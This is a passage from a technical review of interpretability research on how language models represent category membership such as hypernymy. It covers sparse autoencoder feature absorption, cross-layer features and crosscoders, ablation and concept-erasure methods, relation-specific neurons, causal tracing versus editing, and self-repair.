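Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope features "locally redundant" and attribute this to how the SAEs were trained. But they applied LlamaScope only to two 8B models, and applied no other SAE family to those models, so the redundancy could come from the models instead. The two rows for Gemma 3 1B are better evidence that the choice of SAE dictionary matters, because they compare two dictionaries on the same model. Nearly all the words seem redundant with one dictionary, and about two thirds with the other.

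Diera and Scherp's SAE for Llama has the same number of features as LlamaScope and may belong to the same family. If so, removing a few features may have little effect on any concept, including hypernymy. Repeating the experiment with a second SAE for Llama would show how much of the result depends on the SAE.

### How a general class disappears into specific features

SAEs can be unreliable on hierarchies because of what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. They found that a feature for a general class often fails to activate on some members of the class, because features for those members have absorbed the general direction.

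The sparsity penalty can cause an SAE's "animal" feature to stay off at "dog" while still responding to other animals. Suppose that "animal" is the direction (1, 0), that whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals is (0, 1), and that the hidden state at "dog" is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. It can instead use a single "dog" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has less total activity, so the sparsity penalty favors it.

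Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy dataset with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, as "dog" occurs only with "animal", the SAE learned a general feature that did not activate when the specific one was present, and a specific feature that contained both directions.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, using first letters as the general class. One feature at layer 3 responded to words starting with S, but not to "short", which activated a feature for that specific word. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first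 letter. Removing everything in the feature except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs that they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured it on 35% of a letter's tokens. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that several specific features often together replace one general feature. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when concepts are nested, training can settle on solutions with absorption, such as one feature for Border Collies and another for the remaining breeds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found that absorption also systematically damages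 the hierarchies that SAEs learn from images.

Absorption can easily look like redundancy in a removal experiment. In the example above, the hidden state at "dog" contains "animal" once. Zeroing the "animal" feature has no effect because it was already off, and the "dog" feature still carries the category. Across many animals, dozens of features would each carry a piece of the class, although the model has only one direction for it.

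SAEs can also split a concept by context. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how an SAE might learn several features for colour, each responding only in certain grammatical roles or kinds of text. In standard SAEs, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features belonged to a pair that the paper classes as redundant.

Absorption doesn't readily explain why hypernymy and hyponymy differ, though. Every pair in both relations has one general and one specific word, so absorption should scatter the general class in both. It still makes the number of features involved a poor guide to how the model itself stores the relation.

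Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the opposite case, in which a general feature replaces the specific ones. Their calculation shows when each should happen. Suppose that k members of a class are present at once, that each shares the class direction but also has a part of its own of length α, and that every active feature costs λ. One feature per member reconstructs everything and costs λk. A single class feature costs λ but loses all the members' own parts, which adds an error of α²k. The class feature is cheaper when

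λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two members and α = 0.5, that means λ must be above 0.5. With one member, the loss is λ using the specific feature and λ + α² using the class feature, so the specific feature's is always lower. The hidden state at a single word usually describes one thing, so Chanin and colleagues' kind of absorption should be more common there.

Zhang and colleagues also tested WordNet families in Pythia-160M. The pattern they predicted in the SAE's directions appeared at layers 6 and 11, was weaker at layer 9 and was absent at layer 3. This result is tentative because their preregistered test failed. They then chose new measures, a different one for each of the two main layers, which held up on families they had set aside.

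Their interventions at layer 6 were measured on the model's own output. Adding the direction for a class raised the model's preference for the class by 0.052, and adding the direction for one of its members raised it just as much. Removing the class direction lowered the preference by only 0.009. So adding a direction can also change the model's own predictions far more than removing it does. One reason may be that researchers choose how much of a direction to add but can remove only as much as is already there.

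### Following features from one layer to the next

An ordinary SAE describes only the layer it was trained on. To learn whether a feature exists at other depths, researchers can train one SAE per layer and match features by the similarity of their directions. Cho and colleagues counted a feature as persisting if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.3 with some feature in the next layer, about three times the average for random pairs:

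| Step | GPT-2: share persisting | Gemma 2 2B: share persisting |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 13% | 17% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 84% | 48% |
| Later steps | 60–70% | over 95% |

Most features of the lowest layer therefore have no counterpart one layer up, while most later features do. But 0.3 is a loose threshold, and even features with very similar directions can function differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between SAEs that were trained on the same layer of an image model and differed only in their random seed. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of matched pairs had similar effects on the output. Matches between different layers are probably no more reliable.

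*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) compared features in adjacent layers statistically. It found that many features pass through from the layer below, while others combine earlier features in a roughly logical way (such as "A and not B") or become more specialised. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches features using only the SAEs' weights. Its success depends on how sparse the SAEs are, and accurate matching becomes difficult when more than about 100 features are active at a time.

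Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided having to match features across layers by training a single SAE on the hidden states of every layer, so the same feature can be active at any layer. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because information tends to persist in the residual stream.

A feature was usually active at only one layer for a given token, but that layer differed between tokens. The measure was the variance of the layer numbers at which a feature was active. If a feature is active only at layer 4 on half of its tokens and only at layer 12 on the other half, the variance is 16 over all tokens but zero for each single token. In eight models, a typical feature's variance over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together. Its variance within a single token was only about 1 to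 10% of its variance over all tokens.

This can be consistent with the high persistence in Gemma, because matching directions only shows that both layers' dictionaries contain a similar feature, not that both features are active on the same word. A feature can also become inactive while its information remains. Lawson and colleagues mostly allowed 32 active features per hidden state and rescaled each hidden state to the same variance. If a "dog" feature contributes 3 units to a hidden state of length 10, and the same 3 units to one of length 30 several layers later, its rescaled strength falls by two thirds. It may then no longer be among the top 32, even though no layer has removed it.

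Hidden states may also change form between layers, so the researchers tried to correct for this with a learned map that translates each layer's states into the last layer's form. In the three Pythia models they tested, features were then active at somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall results were similar.

### Category features over training, depth and scale

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report that features can disappear and return. They gave exam questions to Pythia 12B, recorded the hidden state at the last token and trained SAEs on individual layers. Their categories are school subjects such as physics and law, not classes of things such as dogs.

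To track features across layers, the paper applied each SAE to the hidden states of all the other layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 were very active in the early layers, faded in the middle and partly returned near the end. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active only close to their own layer, and those from layer 30 stayed active through the upper layers. The paper suggests that early and late layers may both represent details of individual tokens.

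Fewer than 3% of the category features were active during the first 1,000 training steps. The share was over 99% by the end of training, after a sharp dip between steps 20,000 and 30,000. It also jumped with model size, from under 5% in models below 200 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million.

Such sudden changes may come from the method. The SAEs had 512 features and allowed exactly one to be active per question. If the hidden states at another layer are all shifted in the same direction, most questions may activate the same feature, and the other features will look absent even if the information is intact. The comparisons over training and size have a similar weakness because they measure how well other hidden states fit a dictionary made for the finished 12B model. The features also match subjects only loosely: the best match for history was a feature labelled "Social Dynamics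 and Influence".

Early features return near the output, which could mean that late layers write the same information again or that the late hidden states shift back towards the form of the early ones. Sawmya and colleagues didn't intervene on the model, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

### One feature for many layers

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several layers at once. It computes one set of activations f from all of them and reconstructs each layer l with its own set of directions. With layers in place of the separate models that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) compares, the loss has roughly this form:

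Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ Σₗ ‖wⱼˡ‖

Here wⱼˡ is feature j's direction at layer l, which can change between layers. Its length shows how much the feature contributes at that layer. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses these lengths to find the stages of a model's training at which a feature is present, and the same comparison works for layers.

Barez and colleagues see removing duplicates as a main advantage of crosscoders. If layer 5 writes "dog" and the residual stream carries it to layer 32, separate SAEs for each layer may represent it with 28 features, while a crosscoder can use one. We would therefore expect a single write to produce a crosscoder feature with long directions at all 28 layers. Like a probe that succeeds at all those layers, such a feature shows that the information is available there, but not that several layers supplied it or that the model uses it.

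How many layers a feature spans also depends on the training method. *fmxcoders* (2026) notes that the reconstruction objective doesn't stop a feature from depending on a single layer. It therefore hides randomly chosen layers from the encoder during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them. A feature that relies on one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. Hiding layers more often leaves fewer single-layer features, so a count of features that span many layers partly reflects how often layers were hidden.

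*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes acausal crosscoders, which reconstruct the layers they read, from causal ones, which predict later layers from earlier ones. Cross-layer transcoders are causal. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.

Predicting each layer's contribution instead of the stream helps show which layers write a category. If only the MLP in layer 5 writes "dog", the feature should have a long direction at layer 5 and almost none afterwards. If the MLPs in layers 5, 9 and 14 all write it, the feature should have long directions at all three. But the feature would look the same if layers 9 and 14 wrote "dog" only because they read it from layer 5. Distinguishing these cases requires removing layer 5's contribution and checking whether the later layers still write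 "dog".

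## What happens when the information is removed at one layer?

To stop layer 5 from adding "dog", a researcher must replace the layer's output with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Zero ablation sets a contribution, or a single neuron's activation, to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another random input. Swap ablation uses the value from a matched input that has a different correct answer, such as one with "elm" in place of "beagle".

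Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all four on one scale. Suppose a neuron has activation a(x) on one prompt and a(x′) on its matched partner. With m for the midpoint between them and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes whatever distinguished the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other prompt. For example, an invented neuron responds to dogs but never switches off completely. Its activation averages 4 and is 6 at "beagle", 2 at "elm", 4.5 at "dingo" and 3.5 at "fern".

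| Ablation | New activation | Dose at "beagle" (partner "elm") | Dose at "dingo" (partner "fern") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | +1 | +1 |
| Resample, from a word with activation 5 | 5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | the partner's | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | −8 |

After zero ablation, "beagle" looks less like a dog than "elm" does, so if the model then stops answering "dog", the ablation may have added a signal against "dog" as well as removing the one for it. The resampled value weakens the dog signal at "beagle" but strengthens it at "dingo". Mean ablation comes closest to plain removal here, but only because the average happens to equal both midpoints.

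### Removing a whole layer

The crudest removal skips a layer entirely and passes its input straight to the next. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, did this to single layers of three open models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Their score is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses:

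relevance = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − chance, 0) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If chance is 0.25 and removing a layer lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.50, the layer's relevance is 0.5, because half of the accuracy above chance is lost. In OLMo, removing layer 16 lowered accuracy by an average of 66%. Removing layer 14 lowered it by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 25%.

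None of this helps much in locating a single relation. If OLMo stops completing "A beagle is a kind of" with "dog" when layer 16 is removed, it has probably lost many other abilities too, perhaps including the ability to make sense of the prompt. If it still answers "dog" without layer 14, an earlier layer may have already put the category in the residual stream. Removing a layer also gives every later layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this can matter a great deal even when the removed layer barely changes the hidden state. They construct a transformer in which removing the layer that changes its input least reduces accuracy from perfect to zero, because later layers amplify the small change it makes.

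A small deletion can also cause general damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that deleting two dimensions of the residual stream destroyed 82 to 96% of the ability to continue a repeated sequence in six models. After such a deletion, a model could fail a test of category membership that begins with solved examples, even if its information about dogs were intact.

### Erasing one concept

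Concept erasure is meant to remove a single property and leave the rest. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of interpretability methods, counts an erasure as successful if it degrades the behavior that depends on the concept without changing other behavior. It adds that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it.

Two linear methods are commonly used to remove the information. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the probe's direction from every hidden state, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until the probes do no better than guessing, which may require deleting many directions. LEACE, from 2023, needs no repetition. It calculates the smallest average squared change to the hidden states that leaves them uncorrelated with the property.

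For a yes-or-no property such as "is a dog", zero correlation means that dogs and non-dogs have the same average hidden state, μ. A short argument shows why this defeats linear probes. A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score w · h + b, so its average score is w · μ + b in both classes. Logistic regression's loss L is convex, which means that the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average score. With z for the label, therefore,

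average of L(w · h + b, z) ≥ average of L(w · μ + b, z)

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that ignores the hidden state and gives every word the same score. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best probe of this kind.

The guarantee covers only the loss of linear probes. Suppose that along one axis half of the dogs lie at −1, the other half at +1, and everything else at 0. The averages are equal, so logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. Yet the rule "above 0.5 is a dog" is right 75% of the time if the classes are equally common, and an MLP with one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones can recover the category completely. Erasure also disturbs anything correlated with the erased property. Erasing "dog" is likely to affect "barks" and "pet" too, so a wrong answer afterwards may not be due only to the missing category.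 The guarantee also applies only to the layer and the kind of text used to calculate the erasure.

No published study appears to erase hypernymy from a language model one layer at a time and then test the model's answers. Cao and colleagues removed the word or its context, not the relation. Sakata and colleagues edited every layer at once, and Diera and Scherp measured only a probe's response. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They removed a class direction and measured the model's own preference, but only at one layer, so their results can't show how the effect changes with depth. Other removal experiments concern factual relations or inferences that depend on categories.

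### Silencing the neurons for a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched Llama 2 for MLP neurons specific to each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's father. None of the 12 is hypernymy. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their average activation distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero, out of about 836,000 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Most of the 3,000 were in the middle layers.

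Silencing the neurons notably lowered accuracy for most relations on 50 held-out facts per relation, while silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The held-out facts had new subjects but the same prompt templates, so the neurons might respond to the wording rather than the relation. But silencing them also lowered accuracy on translated prompts in nearly all of the five other languages tested, which makes that explanation less likely.

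The effect of silencing neurons varied widely between relations. Silencing 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50% for the constellation a star belongs to, while accuracy for people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were silenced. To test whether the effects accumulate, Liu and colleagues took the facts that the smaller Llama still answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons silenced, but not with the top 3,000. They then silenced only the additional 2,000. Across all 12 relations, the model got 25 of these 103 facts wrong. It answered the other 78 correctly when either group was silenced alone, but not when both were.

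This pattern looks like redundancy, but backup could produce the same counts. Contributions that simply add up, as in the earlier example of three writers, could produce them too, because the experiment measures accuracy. The groups also contain neurons from many layers, so the experiment doesn't show that one layer can replace another.

Facts that the Llama models still recalled after 3,000 neurons were silenced tended to appear more often than forgotten facts in a large public text collection, which Liu and colleagues used as a stand-in for Llama's training data. The difference was statistically significant for the 13-billion-parameter model (p = 0.03) but not for the smaller one (p = 0.11). The model may be able to recall a frequent fact from more sources, or it may just favor the correct answer by a larger margin to begin with.

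The losses don't always build up gradually. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified attention heads for capabilities such as arithmetic and found that removing the top five did substantial damage, while removing more added less and less. It estimates that a task usually has fewer than five such heads. With so few, most of the remaining heads contribute little to the task, so this plateau is not evidence that they compensate for the ones removed.

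Liu and colleagues also searched for neurons specific to concepts, such as "company" and "city". Some of these overlapped with the neurons for related relations, but most of the neurons they found in the larger Llama were specific to either a concept or a relation. This fits the distinction between a word's category and the relation needed to complete a prompt. Liu and colleagues did not silence the concept neurons, so we don't know whether the model needs them to classify anything.

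### Swapping "is a kind of"

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested a relation much closer to hypernymy. They told models that dogs are "daxable" and asked whether corgis are too. The property is invented, so the model can't have memorised the answer and has to infer whether corgis are dogs.

The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden state at one layer and token. The rotation is meant to collect the relevant information in some of the coordinates, which the researchers then replaced with the same coordinates from another prompt. If a prompt about dogs and corgis receives the coordinates from one about dogs and chairs, the answer should change from "yes" to "no". The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer. If the swaps had no effect,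 the score would be about 0.5, because the answer should stay the same for roughly half of the prompt pairs.

Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, at layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. They worked poorly at the first noun, as expected, because the model has not yet processed the second. The table compares the best swaps with the models' own accuracy. Its last column covers only deceptive pairs, in which a member doesn't resemble its category or a non-member closely resembles it, as a bee resembles a bird.

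| Model | Model's own accuracy | Best swap, all pairs | Best swap, deceptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop in the last column that category membership and similarity are entangled in the models' representations. But the models' own answers are also worse when similarity is misleading. If half the pairs were deceptive and Gemma 2 9B got all the others right, an overall accuracy of 0.85 would mean 0.70 on the deceptive pairs, close to the 0.67 for swaps. The models clearly rely on similarity as well as membership, but it is less clear whether the swapped coordinates mix the two any more than the models' answers do.

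A swap at a single layer thus works about as often as the model answers correctly without one. After layer 10 of Mistral, the rest of the model usually doesn't override the inserted relation. This doesn't show that the relation was present only at that layer, because a swap adds evidence for the opposite answer, which may outweigh any remaining copies of the original relation. Removing the information without inserting its opposite would be a better test.

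### Where tracing points and where editing works

ROME's choice of layer was based on causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject, such as "Space Needle", until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring it in the middle layers at the subject's last token was especially effective, which they took as a sign that the MLPs there store facts.

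In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit when changing a fact. For each fact, they compared the size of the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect.

Benz and colleagues give an example of the same mismatch. For Elon Musk's birthplace, causal tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to layer 7, but their tool edits layer 17 by default, and editing either layer gave similar results. In the two Space Needle prompts mentioned earlier, "Seattle" was already among the top ten words when they translated the hidden states at layers 3 and 2 into vocabulary, more than ten layers below those tracing identified.

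Tracing and editing can disagree because they test different things. Tracing finds a state that is enough to bring back the original answer. If several layers each write "Seattle", restoring the state after any of them might bring it back, so a peak at one layer doesn't rule out the others. Editing finds a place where a new answer can override the old one. This may work at any layer that writes to the subject before attention has finished copying from it, wherever the original fact came from. Neither method can therefore establish that "the fact is in layer 17". It is more defensible to name the operation, for example by saying that an edit at layer 17 changes the answer for a given set of prompts.

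### Different searches, many of the same heads

Searching separately for the components behind each relation can also make the relations look more separate than they are. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied prompts that put a true but irrelevant statement before the question, as in "The sparrow is a kind of bird. The salmon is a kind of". The first sentence makes the model more likely to answer "bird". In Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for the 80 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose removal would best restore the model's preference for the right answer.

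Zheng and Shi ran this search on 19 kinds of word pair, in four families. The taxonomy family has five kinds, which cover hypernymy for animals, plants, artifacts, foods and vehicles. Each search returned a different set of heads. But when they searched on all the kinds together, they found a set of 80 heads that shared 33 on average with each single-kind set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80, 75 appeared in at least one single-kind set.

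The next table shows the share of the lost preference that each removal restored. A value above 1 means the removal raised the model's preference for the right answer by more than the irrelevant sentence had lowered it.

| Set of 80 heads removed | Taxonomy | Average of the four families |
|---|---|---|
| Found on all kinds together | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| Found on the one kind tested | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Found on its family | 0.94 | 1.31 |
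| Found on its family, excluding the heads found on all kinds together | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Zheng and Shi conclude that a shared set of heads accounts for most of the restored preference, with smaller additions for each family and kind. Heads that the single-kind searches rarely returned restored only 8% of the lost preference. In the taxonomy family, however, excluding the shared heads did not weaken the effect. The last row shows that 80 heads from outside the shared set still restored nearly all of the lost preference on average. Two searches can therefore return completely different heads that restore the answer about equally well, so different lists are poor evidence for separate mechanisms.

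These heads promote a word copied from the prompt and may not retrieve the fact that a salmon is a fish. Removing the shared set of heads barely affected ordinary completions on a separate collection of relations, so the model seems able to complete most of them without these heads. The study is relevant to how to compare search results, but it doesn't show where the model encodes hypernymy.

### Does the model repair itself?

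Sometimes a model keeps its answer after a removal because later components change their output. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a layer from Chinchilla 7B, later layers made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Ahmad and colleagues attributed part of the effect to late MLPs that normally reduce the score of the leading token.

Rushing and Nanda studied such self-repair more systematically in 2024. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, they attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to a few neurons that counteract an earlier attention head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Normalisation can repair some of the damage without any component changing its output. If removing a contribution shortens the hidden state from length 10 to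 8, dividing by the length gives everything that remains 25% more weight.

In the standard example, GPT-2 small should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong and colleagues report that removing the three attention heads that mainly write this name lowers its margin over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

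Gong and colleagues search for such backups with the shortcut described earlier. If D(u) measures how strongly removing component u changes the output of the intact model, and D(u | S) measures the same after removing the main set S, the score is

growth = D(u | S) − D(u)

This ranking scored 0.94, where 1 would mean that it placed all eight known backups above every other head and 0.5 would be chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their ranking's score fell to 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the removal does. Holding the recovered heads at their normal outputs after removing the main ones sharply lowered the margin, which shows that much of the repair comes from the recovered heads' response.

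Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that such components wake up when they are needed. They argue that most of them are already at work in the intact model, opposing the signal that the researcher later removes. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether statements were true or false, pairing statements that differed in a single detail. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons, the core, whose swap lowered the margin for the right verdict by 53 to 57%. (They call this the core's share of the effect. But swapping the entire computation would reverse the margin and not merely reduce it to zero, so by that standard the core's share is about 26 to 28%.)

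They then gave the core different doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution E followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a direction that opposes the core and positive for one that passes its signal on. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. A component that switched on only when the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend in these lines. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change examined.

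The proportion of opposing directions can't be generalised, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", and tested only one task at one token. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven opposed the core.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Take three invented components that affect the score for "dog", treating the two papers' measures of an effect as the same and squaring the effect to get D:

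| Component | own | γ | Intact model (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal swapped (λ = −1) | Growth in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the signal and has no other source | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Opposes the signal and has another source | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Ignores the signal and has another source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The component in the second row has no net effect in the intact model but supports "dog" once the signal is removed, so Gong and colleagues would count it as a dormant backup. It also fits Ahmad and colleagues' straight line exactly. A component can look dormant because its own support for "dog" and its opposition to the signal cancel out.

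For redundancy, a component's contribution at dose 0 matters more than whether its response is linear or switch-like. At that dose, the core no longer distinguishes the two prompts, so a component can support the right answer only if it gets the information by another route. The contributions of the first two components each rise by one unit when the signal disappears, so both would look like self-repair. But only the second has another source for the fact that a beagle is a dog. The first just stops suppressing "dog", and the model would lose the answer if nothing else supplied the category. The third component is also a second source, but ranking components by growth would miss it because it produces no repair.

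The choice of ablation can therefore make it look as if there is a second source. After a swap, the first component adds a unit in favor of "dog" only because it opposes the inserted "tree" signal. Zero ablation can have the same effect when it overshoots, as it did at "beagle" in the earlier example with a dose of −2. A researcher who finds that "dog" survives such an ablation should repeat it at a dose of 0 and measure the remaining margin before calling the category redundant.
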